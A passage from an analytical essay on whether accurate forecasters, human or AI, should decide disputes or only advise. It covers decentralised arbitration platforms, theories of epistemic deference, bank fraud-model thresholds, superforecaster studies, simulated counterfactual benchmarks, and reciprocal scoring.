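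People also dispute easy cases, however. A debtor may contest an obvious debt just to delay payment, and many bets concern public events. In such cases the truth probably is the focal point. But the system is least reliable when a dispute is difficult, even if no voter has a financial stake in the result.

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel go further and argue that Kleros and UMA would not be adjudicating even if they always reached the right result, because "guessing and judging are not the same activity". An arbitrator decides which answer the facts and the law best support, while a juror on these platforms tries to predict which answer other people will choose. Members of a tribunal also try to persuade one another and give reasons that others can criticise. Kleros hides jurors' votes from each other until voting ends, so that they will coordinate without discussion.

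They conclude that decisions from these platforms should not count as arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under the New York Convention of 1958. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* is more hopeful and suggests that a hybrid system could combine the platforms' methods with the safeguards of ordinary arbitration.

### Forecasters scored against facts

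The complaint about majorities doesn't apply to an ordinary forecaster. If the juror who is 90% sure about the seller were given a Brier score once the truth came out, the best answer would be 90%, whatever anyone else thought. A judge and an ordinary forecaster who were asked whether a shipment was already damaged when it arrived would be trying to answer the same question.

Prediction markets fall in between, because traders can also make money by reselling to each other. Allensworth gives the example of a 2005 US Supreme Court vacancy. Hours before the president nominated John Roberts, contracts on another judge, Edith Clement, were selling for 80 cents, largely because people were repeating what others had said. A trader who expected the price to stay high could sensibly buy at 79 cents without believing that Clement would be chosen. But anyone still holding those contracts lost money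 when the announcement made them worthless. A Kleros vote has no later announcement that would make a wrong majority lose money.

This defence works only if forecasts can be scored against something other than opinion. If the only answer comes from a panel of experts, the forecaster is again predicting opinions, as traders would in a predictocracy. An AI arbitrator trained to predict how human judges would rule would also be predicting opinions.

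The demand for reasons and deliberation also remains, and it combines two concerns. Discussion may help a tribunal reach the right answer, but if forecasters were more accurate without it, this would no longer be a reason to prefer the tribunal. Reasons also let the losing side check whether the arbitrator misread a document or ignored a defence, which they cannot do if they are given only a probability such as 85%. Not all recognised courts meet the demand in full, though, since common-law juries deliberate but normally give no reasons for their verdicts.

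### Law as a prediction of what courts will do

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued in 1897 that the law consists of prophecies about what courts will do, a view that makes prediction look much closer to judging. People pay lawyers because they want to know when the state will use its power against them, and a lawyer who tells a client that a contract is valid is in effect predicting that a court would enforce it. If Holmes was right, someone who could forecast court decisions very accurately would know the law as well as anyone.

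Predicting what other people will decide can be part of a judge's job. When an American federal court has to apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled, it often tries to predict how that court would rule.

Holmes's view works best for people outside the court. A lawyer may predict that a judge will rule against a tenant because the judge dislikes tenants. That prediction may be excellent advice for the tenant, but the judge can't use it as a reason for the ruling. A state's highest court also has no higher state court whose decision it could predict. If its judges promised to follow a forecast of their own ruling, the forecast would come true whether it favored the tenant or the landlord, so they would need some other basis for deciding the case.

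## Accurate predictors as advisers rather than deciders

Judges cannot settle a case by forecasting their own ruling, but they may still want the best available forecast of the facts. The middle position is that forecasters with a good record should be heard, and should sometimes have a great deal of influence, while someone else makes the decision. Courts already treat expert witnesses this way. Its proponents need to explain how much weight a forecaster's advice should get, because if the person in charge always follows it, the forecaster is effectively making the decision.

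### How much weight an adviser deserves

Suppose a compliance officer at a bank thinks there is a 60% chance that a large transfer is fraudulent. A forecasting model with a better record than the officer's estimates the chance at 95%. What should the officer now believe?

On the pre-emption view, the answer is 95%. Raz held that an authority's directives should replace people's own judgment about what to do, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the view with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light, who may be in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law. Likewise, the officer would still have reasons for saying 60% but would set them aside. As Jäger notes, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so her theory can cover a forecasting model.

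Lackey rejects pre-emption and defends the total-evidence view, according to which a listener should treat an expert's opinion as evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. There is no formula for this weighing, and what the officer should believe depends on where the 60% came from.

If the officer and the model use the same records, and the model predicts more accurately from them, the officer's 60% estimate adds nothing to the model's 95%. If the model is well calibrated, 95 of every 100 such transfers are fraudulent. The officer should then expect a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.048 by accepting the model's figure and 0.078 by averaging the two estimates to get 77.5%. If the bank blocks only transfers with more than a 90% chance of fraud, averaging would also let this one through. Popowicz argues in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* that any weight people give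 their own view in such cases moves them away from the figure more likely to be right.

Suppose the officer has also phoned the customer's lawyer, who confirmed that the money is a deposit on a house. The model's data doesn't include the call. If such a confirmation is four times as likely for a genuine transfer as for a fraudulent one, the model's 19 to 1 odds of fraud fall to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%, and the transfer goes through. The call is worth adding because it is new information, but the officer's 60% is not used, since the model has already assessed the same records more accurately.

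Zagzebski supports pre-emption with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time. She concludes that once people have identified an expert, they should always follow the expert's advice.

Lackey replies that people could match the rats without setting any reasons aside, by treating the expert's word as strong enough to outweigh everything else. She also thinks they could do better than the rats by following the expert except when they are certain the expert is wrong. Whether they would do better depends on how often they are right when they feel certain. In the flood-prone valley, where the forecaster is right 90% of the time, a villager who overrules the forecaster five times in 100 and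 is right four of those times will be right 93% of the time overall, but one who overrules the forecaster ten times in 100 and is right four of those times will be right only 88% of the time.

The hardest cases for pre-emption involve absurd advice. If a trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, Zagzebski would let the patient stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by weighing it against other knowledge, which pre-emption forbids. *Preemptive Authority* defends the view, noting that some outrageous expert judgments are true, so sounding outrageous isn't enough to discredit one. It argues that pre-emption still leaves laypeople with grounds for rejecting some of the false ones.

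For AI systems, Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule that takes something from each side. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

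Lange presents this rule as a total-evidence view, but when none of the exceptions applies, an officer who follows it does what Zagzebski would recommend. The phone call falls under the last exception. The rule also handles the case of the doctor's 4,000 pills less well than it might, because the absurdity of the advice could be a user's only reason to invoke an exception.

### Whether trusting a forecast means giving up the decision

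If the officer should usually accept the model's probability, keeping the officer in charge may seem pointless. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney, with the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions".

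The slogan is narrower than it sounds and doesn't justify letting accurate forecasters rule. A person can defer to a weather forecaster on decisions that depend only on tomorrow's weather without deferring on whether to throw out old bananas. The definition also concerns only whose probabilities to use, so the forecaster doesn't get to decide how much someone minds getting wet.

*local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who would do at least as well by letting a slightly overconfident expert decide, whatever was at stake. But that person must choose whether to delegate before learning the expert's probability. A bank officer who sees the model's figure first can always follow it, and can also use information from a phone call. Accuracy therefore favours handing over the decision only if the officer would use the figure badly, which can happen, as the people watching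 the lights showed.

### Prediction and judgment

The economics paper *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent advances in AI as improvements in prediction. It uses "judgment" for the process of working out the payoffs, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise. In this division of work, an accurate predictor gives the probabilities of those situations to the person it advises, who works out the payoffs.

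The bank's 90% threshold rests on a judgment of this kind, that blocking a genuine transfer is nine times as bad as allowing a fraudulent one. An officer who thought it only three times as bad would use a threshold of 75%. After the phone call, with the chance of fraud at 83%, that officer would block the transfer, but the bank's rule would allow it.

In practice, predicting and deciding overlap, because somebody has to choose what the model predicts, and that choice reflects a view about what matters. Suppose a customer insists on sending money to someone they met online who is almost certainly a romance scammer. A model that predicts whether the customer authorised the payment will approve it, but a model that predicts whether the customer will regret the payment may not.

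Payoffs also depend on further predictions. Blocking the house deposit does far more harm if the seller will walk away tonight than if the seller will wait until Monday. An officer who worked out the payoffs without the model would have to guess what the seller will do, and the model's prediction might be more accurate.

A model is an adviser only in the cases that reach a person, and a cut-off in the software can hide the decision made about the rest. If the model shows officers only transfers with at least an 80% chance of fraud, then whoever chose that figure has approved every transfer at 79%, and no officer will review them.

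In Popowicz's example of a patient and a doctor, the best treatment depends partly on whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one, which is a matter of payoffs. But the patient also knows about symptoms that the doctor cannot observe, and these affect the diagnosis. Under a strict division of labour, the doctor would ask the patient only for preferences and would lose some of the evidence.

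The division between adviser and decider works best for large numbers of similar decisions, such as card payments, where an organisation can define the outcome and set the payoffs in advance. It works less well for a custody case, where the judge may not know what is at stake until the evidence comes out.

### Powers between advice and rule

An institution can give a forecaster more influence than an ordinary adviser without giving it the final decision. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might have towards those who know better, if not a duty simply to adopt their beliefs. One possibility is a duty to explain any disagreement, so an official who rejected a 95% forecast would have to give reasons in writing.

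Requiring officials to respond to advice addresses the complaint that they can ignore good advice without consequence. It is also consistent with Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss, because officials can still say no, and it gives the losing party reasons to challenge. However, if officials have to write reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is easier, and the rule will push them to follow the advice. Requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements too would reduce this pressure.

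The duty should apply to the forecaster too. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. The oncologist knows the diagnosis is correct but can't answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks such an expert shouldn't assert it. An official who announces a decision because a model's output was 95% is in much the same position, unless the model also supplies evidence that the official can examine.

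Institutions could also let forecasters delay a decision. Suppose that holding a genuine transfer for a day is only a tenth as bad as letting a fraud through, and that a day's investigation would reveal the truth. Holding the transfer is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, far below the bank's threshold for blocking it. This power therefore suits forecasters who are good at noticing danger but not accurate enough to justify an irreversible step. It also leaves time to hear from the customer, which partly answers the objection that a forecast is no substitute for a hearing. But a delay can amount to a refusal if the house seller won't wait, so the power needs a time limit and a ban on repeated use.

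A forecaster could also refer cases to someone more senior. Lange's four exceptions would be sensible triggers for referral. For example, a model that had learned from domestic payments could refer a foreign one, and a disagreement between two good models could go to a committee. Referral addresses the worry that a record on one kind of question proves little about another, because unfamiliar cases go to people. It would not catch cases that the model wrongly treats as familiar. To find those, the committee would have to examine some unreferred cases.

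The strongest of these powers is to make provisional decisions that stand unless someone appeals. UMA's approved proposers have something like this power over Polymarket bets, since their answers take effect if nobody disputes them. This arrangement suits small disputes, because most people get a quick answer and anyone who wants a reasoned judgment can ask for one. The forecaster still needs a lawful appointment or the parties' consent, so the arrangement weakens Estlund's objection but doesn't remove it.

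Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. If a forecaster gets 100 of 1,000 provisional decisions wrong and people appeal a fifth of those mistakes, 80 will stand even if every appeal succeeds. Those 80 may mostly affect people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know that they can appeal. The people hearing appeals also need to look at the evidence before they see the forecast, or they may defer to it.

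### When advisers become deciders

Critics of the middle position usually argue that it doesn't last. An officer who finds that the model is nearly always right will stop checking, and the bank will have an automatic system whose decisions a human merely signs. Cheap forecasts make this more likely. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an official could consult one only occasionally. An AI forecaster can give the official a probability for every case.

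Lange gives several reasons to expect people to defer too much to AI. Its general success may lead them to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them about a human expert. And specialists who always accept its answers may lose the skill to notice a mistake. Lackey makes a similar point about human authorities. Someone who relies completely on one and then loses faith in it may have gathered no other evidence to fall back on.

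These arguments are plausible, but Lange doesn't measure how often such deference happens, and the experiment with the lights shows people making the opposite mistake. A bank could find out which problem it has by mixing into its officers' work 50 genuine transfers, each with a false warning of a 95% chance of fraud. If the officers blocked 48 of them, their review would be adding very little. The bank would also need to count how often officers overruled correct warnings, because an officer who distrusted every warning would pass the first test.

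Officers who can't tell the model's errors from its successes do best to follow it every time, so routine deference isn't necessarily a mistake. But the bank misleads customers by telling them that a person has considered their case when nobody has. Instead of keeping officers only to sign, it could admit that it relies on the model alone and offer a proper appeal, or it could give officers the time and information to find relevant facts missing from the model's data.

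In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) looks at an earlier step, whether to let AI forecast at all. He doesn't list which decisions forecasts may make, but both of his worries bear on the question. One is that forecasts can shape the future as well as describe it, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that produce them. He cites Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. If a lender's model predicts that a shop will go bankrupt and can also cut off the shop's credit, it may cause the bankruptcy and gain a better record from it. This is a good reason to keep a forecaster's power to act separate from the record that justifies it.

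Harford also worries that people lose something when they stop making forecasts themselves, much as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking involved in drafting it. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He concludes that people should think hard before handing forecasting over to machines entirely.

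A bank could keep some of this benefit by having officers write down their own estimates before they see the model's. Raz warned against forming an independent opinion and then merely adjusting it towards the authority's, but officers can record an estimate of 60% without letting it influence the decision. Once the bank learned which transfers were fraudulent, it could compare the two sets of estimates and identify the kinds of case, if any, in which officers should overrule the model.

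## Whether forecasting skill carries over to disputed facts

A bank can compare its officers with a model on the work they do, because it eventually learns which transfers were fraudulent. A court that appoints a superforecaster to find facts has less direct evidence of skill, because the superforecaster's record covers elections, wars and epidemics, while the case may depend on whether a clerk forged a signature. The appointment makes sense only if skill at forecasting carries over to judging disputed facts, which psychologists call transfer.

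Some forecasting skill may carry over to disputed facts, since forecasters and fact-finders both have to decide how sure to be from incomplete evidence. But some habits that help in tournaments are no use for questions about the past. Many tournament questions are about whether something will change before a deadline, and forecasters can do well on them by remembering that most things change slowly. That doesn't help establish who signed a document last March. Forecasters can also revise their estimates as news comes in, whereas a judge usually decides once, using evidence that two opposing parties have selected.

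Experts tend to predict better when they get regular, clear feedback. Mellers and colleagues cite weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, who are all well calibrated in their own fields. A judge can decide thousands of cases without finding out which verdicts were wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called the effects of transfer of training "somewhat on the modest side" but thought it too extreme to say that nothing transfers. He advised people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about.

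### Superforecasters in the laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from two online surveys that Mellers and colleagues ran six months apart. They gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, less accurate "regular" forecasters from the same tournaments, and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates with no tournament experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. Some forecasters answered both.

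For five problems in the second survey, people had to work out a probability from new evidence. In one, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts have cracks. A scanner detects 9 of those 10 but wrongly flags 10 of the 990 sound parts. If the scanner flags a part, how likely is it to be cracked? The scanner flags 19 parts, 9 of them cracked, so the answer is 9/19, or about 47%. People who think only about the scanner's 90% detection rate give a much higher figure. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer to each problem.

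| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Ball from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Positive mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Positive HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

This is a large advantage in a skill that courts need. Someone who could solve these problems would have been more likely to see what was wrong with the 1-in-73-million figure at Sally Clark's trial. But most superforecasters still got the engine problem wrong, missing by an average of 34 percentage points, about as much as the regular forecasters (37) and undergraduates (36) who got it wrong. Superforecasters did better as a group because more of them knew or applied the correct method, and a court could test for that directly.

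The first survey included a choice between two medical tests. A patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. The first test is positive in 90% of people with the more likely disease and 20% of people without it. The second is positive in 90% of people with the less likely disease and 10% of people without it. The second test separates the diseases better, but many people prefer the first because it will probably confirm what they already suspect, a tendency psychologists call congruence bias. Among superforecasters, 77% chose the better test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. Another question offered a scan that could not change the patient's treatment. Here 71% of superforecasters, 63% of regular forecasters and 38% of undergraduates sensibly declined, though the difference between the two groups of forecasters was small enough to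 be chance.

Only one task was about who had done something. Participants had intercepted a message ordering a missile strike and had to decide whether the Red Team or the Blue Team had sent it. They knew that the message used a certain cipher and a low radio frequency, and they could steal two of four logs, each showing how often one team used one of these features. Suppose a log shows that Red uses the cipher in 70% of its messages. That points to Red if Blue uses it in 20% of its messages, but to Blue if Blue uses it in 95%, so participants needed both teams' logs for the same feature. Only two of the six possible pairs of logs allow this comparison, so someone choosing at random would pick one of them a third of the time.

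Superforecasters chose a useful pair 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%. Superforecasters did slightly better than chance, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The test was weak because each person made only one choice, but superforecasters had hardly any advantage on the task most like a disputed fact.

Both surveys also tested how people interpret words such as "likely". Participants read statements such as one saying that China was "likely" to take over a disputed reef within months, and gave their best estimate of the probability the word meant, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. In the second survey, superforecasters' ranges for "almost certain" were 20 percentage points wide on average, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Superforecasters also put more distance between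 "almost certain" and "almost impossible". But the event described affected their estimates about as much as other people's.

Mellers and colleagues count narrow ranges as a sign of consistency. A narrow range would help a judge interpret a witness's "probably" only if it included what the witness meant, and the surveys provided no way to check what anyone had meant.

### One general ability or several

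In Mellers and colleagues' study, doing well on one kind of judgment task was only weakly related to doing well on others, which suggests that good judgment is not a single ability. The correlations between their measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.20, so one measure typically accounted for only about 4% of the variation in another.

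Mellers and colleagues then combined the measures into one score for each person. The scores correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 and 0.60 in the two surveys, and at 0.73 and 0.84 after a statistical correction for imprecise measurement. The researchers suggest that good judgment "may be a more unitary phenomenon than previously supposed".

The corrected figures don't add much support. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which depends on how closely the parts of the score agree. The corrected and uncorrected figures imply reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, so the correction was large because the parts agreed poorly. It also assumes that the parts all measure one thing, so it can't show that they do.

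The uncorrected figures compare superforecasters with everyone else, including undergraduates who averaged about 20 years old and had no degrees. The forecasters averaged 37 and all had degrees, so age and education could explain part of the gap.

Comparing superforecasters with regular forecasters is fairer, but the regular forecasters worked alone and received no training in probability. Superforecasters had spent months in elite teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes together. They may have learned the right methods there, in which case a court could teach the same methods to its current judges. Response rates add more doubt. In the first survey, 69% of the superforecasters replied, compared with 48% of the regular forecasters. In the second, the rates were 52% and 47%. If people who enjoy such puzzles were the most likely to reply, both groups' scores are too high,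 and it is hard to say which are more inflated.

The surveys also left out most of what makes facts disputed. No participant had to judge a witness, a possibly forged document or a party with money at stake. The engine problem gives the scanner's error rate, which everyone can rely on. In a lawsuit, the equivalent would be how often witnesses like the one testifying lie or misremember, and the parties may dispute that figure throughout the trial.

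Atanasov and Himmelstein cite these results when they suggest that forecasting talent "may be beneficially deployed in other analytically challenging contexts". That inference is reasonable for checking a statistician's report but much more speculative for deciding which of two former business partners is telling the truth.

### Scoring what would have happened

Courts also have to decide what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The workers with mesothelioma, for example, normally had to prove that they would have stayed healthy without a particular employer's negligence. A tournament cannot score answers to such questions, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

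IARPA, the agency behind the original forecasting tournaments, tried to get round this problem with a programme called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. On the programme's page, IARPA points out that organisations constantly draw lessons from claims about what would have worked, although hardly anyone had measured how accurate such claims are. FOCUS therefore used simulated worlds, which its organisers could run again with one thing changed. According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) adds that forecasters read reports of *Civilization* games in which computer players had built rival empires.

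IARPA says its FOCUS programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports that a team of superforecasters did well in the programme's imaginary settings, including a simulated pandemic. If so, this is better evidence that forecasting skill transfers than success on a set of puzzles would be, because the team had to learn how an unfamiliar world worked. One team member, Rich, cautioned, "Our skills don't guarantee that we'll be good decision makers."

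Researchers have since built similar tests for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), the shorter of two papers with that main title, describes copying a saved game of Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, adding 500 gold to one empire's treasury and playing on. Forecasters see a report on the game and predict what will happen after the change. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecasts scored about the same as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, though ten people are too few to say much about human ability.

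The June paper also warns that skill at predicting the game's opponents, which follow fixed rules, "may not transfer cleanly to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries". This warning applies to lawsuits because litigants are human and adapt to their opponents.

In the fuller study, published in November, Lee and colleagues tested 24 AI models on three simulations and replayed most situations 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. The models' ranking closely matched their rankings on two leaderboards of real-world forecasts, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86, but only weakly matched a third, at 0.37. These correlations may reflect general capability rather than transfer between simulated and real worlds, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything. After the researchers adjusted for general capability, none of the three relationships was clearly different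 from zero. Studies of people need the same adjustment. Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.23 between forecasters' accuracy and their scores on an intelligence test, so a superforecaster who did well in court might owe that to intelligence rather than forecasting skill.

For one of the November results, the researchers told the models something true about the next part of a Freeciv game, then asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the new fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by too much or too little. None did better than a simple baseline that ignored the new fact and used the average from other games. A fact-finder faces the same problem with every new witness, because it is usually easier to see which side the testimony favours than to decide how much it should count.

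### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting skill may not even carry over to all forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters as part of a study of long-term dangers to humanity. As Lee and colleagues note, forecasting tournaments could not yet assess accuracy on unlikely, long-run risks. Waiting for outcomes is not enough to solve this problem. Suppose one group gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 5%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the outcome favours the first group by only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. Good scores on questions about next year would help only if skill at those questions carries over to rare disasters, and that is uncertain.

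AI progress is a better test because many forecasts about it can be checked within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most people on the two benchmarks in the table, so typical forecasts for those benchmarks were even further off than his.

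| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

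Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The people with the best general forecasting records therefore predicted AI progress less accurately than people with inside knowledge.

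Todd's assessment is informal. He chose the comparisons, and some of the deadlines had not yet arrived. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and someone who always predicts it will look wise whenever it happens. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 still gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem about the equations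 of fluid flow. A 5% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

The survey is also evidence against simply replacing superforecasters with specialists, because the researchers surveyed had published at leading AI conferences and their median forecast was still wrong by almost three decades.

Alexander reports that some experts don't think these misses reveal any special problem, and there is a good argument for their view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so anyone who makes hundreds of such forecasts will see many of them come true. The misses are also closely related, because test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance of a very fast year, in which five surprising things would all happen. If the five were unrelated and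 each had a 10% chance, the chance of seeing them all would be 1 in 100,000, and the forecaster would look badly wrong. Because they happen together, the chance of seeing them all is 10%, and the forecaster has been surprised only once.

That could excuse one bad year, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year. A forecaster who was equally likely to be too high or too low would be too low four years in a row only one time in 16. The 5% forecast is also harder to excuse because it came after AI had exceeded many earlier predictions. Repeated misses in the same direction are some evidence that superforecasters' methods work less well on AI, though a few related misses don't prove that they are bad at the subject.

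Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasting. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, on the scale where progress was steady, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better. He could correct them because results kept coming in. Someone who moves from forecasting tournaments to deciding old disputes may make equally basic mistakes and never find out.

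Skill can also fail to transfer in the other direction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that people who predicted AI's technical progress well did worse on politics and culture. In 2021, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that carry out tasks. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps, and neither happened as he predicted. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes mostly from two long scenarios that readers graded afterwards. But it fits the view that these forecasters had learned how one subject behaves by extending trends on graphs, and that this method helped little elsewhere.

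### Why the Covid-19 dispute is not a test

The dispute over Covid-19's origin seems to offer a more direct test, because superforecasters gave probabilities for a contested past event and two judges heard the same question argued at length. Good Judgment's 54 superforecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 74%, and both judges in the Rootclaim debate also favoured that explanation. But this agreement doesn't show that either group was right, and the two groups may not have reached their views independently. The debate's result came out on February 18, 2024, near the end of the superforecasters' work, and their estimate for a natural origin rose at the last minute. If some of them were following the judges, the agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who repeat each other.

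Nor can anyone say whether the ten superforecasters who leaned towards an accident showed better or worse judgment than the other 44.

Even if a confession or a newly discovered virus sample settled the question of origin, researchers would learn little about whether forecasting skill carries over, because one case is weak evidence of who would do better on the next dispute. The superforecasters gave 74% to a natural origin and 25% to an accident. Compared with a hypothetical virologist who had given 95% and 5%, they would be behind by 95 to 74, or about 1.3 to 1, if the origin proved natural, and ahead by 25 to 5, or 5 to 1, if it proved to be an accident.

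### An experiment that would test transfer

A proper test needs many disputes about past events whose true answers the organisers know and the participants don't. Criminal cases that DNA evidence later resolved are one possible source, but participants might recognise them, and most disputes involve no DNA evidence.

Organisers could stage disputes instead. They could toss a coin to decide whether an actor damages a crate during a delivery, film the result, and then give participants the paperwork, some photographs and witness statements, including a few from witnesses paid to lie. Computer games could supply cases more cheaply. For example, organisers could keep a complete record of a Freeciv game, hide the entry that shows who broke a treaty, and have two players argue over who did it, with a prize for whoever persuades the participants.

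The participants should include people with a wide range of forecasting scores, along with working judges and investigators. Everyone would give probabilities for the same cases so that their Brier scores were comparable. The organisers would also test participants' intelligence and give a randomly chosen half of them an afternoon course in probability. They could then see whether a good forecasting record predicted anything that an intelligence test didn't, and how much of the superforecasters' advantage other people could learn from the course.

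If the correlation between forecasting and fact-finding scores were 0.2, the average among Mellers and colleagues' measures, the study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation were 0.1, it would need about 800. Each person would also have to judge dozens of cases, because scores based on only a handful would mostly reflect luck.

A test should present half the cases as neutral files and half through advocates who are trying to win. If good forecasters did better than judges on the files but not on the argued cases, a court would have reason to let them assess documents and statistics, but not to let them decide contested trials.

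The organisers should also check how well people's scores on the first 30 cases predict their scores on the next 30. Tetlock's advice to practise on similar questions suggests that the early scores would predict the later ones better than a tournament record would. If so, a court could choose its fact-finders by testing them on staged disputes, without needing to know whether they could forecast elections.

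## What a track record shows when the answer is never revealed

In a staged dispute, the organizer knows the right answer and can score participants' answers against it. The right answer to many real disputes never becomes known, so researchers have tried scoring forecasters against other people's opinions instead.

### Predicting another panel

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so the organisers can calculate payments without knowing the true answer.

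The danger is that everyone settles on an easy answer. The paper imagines Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. A lazy forecaster would say zero, a quick search might suggest 100 million, and careful modelling might suggest 500 million. They could win the prize with any of these figures, as long as they all gave the same one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to work carefully too in order to match her. The method therefore needs people with good records. Kleros also pays its jurors for matching each other, but it selects them by the size of their deposits.

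A forecaster might also ignore a useful article in an obscure language, on the assumption that the other group hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That assumes the chances are independent. If nobody in the group reads the language, they will probably all miss it.

To test the incentive, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten figures for June 30, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned each person to one of three prize schemes and gave 17 superforecasters the same questions. In the table, lower scores mean smaller errors, and zero is the control group's mean.

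| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error score | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Five people drawn by lot | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | The five closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | The five closest to the real outcomes | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

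People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match actual outcomes, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast instead of only its midpoint, people scored the ordinary way, against actual outcomes, did slightly better.

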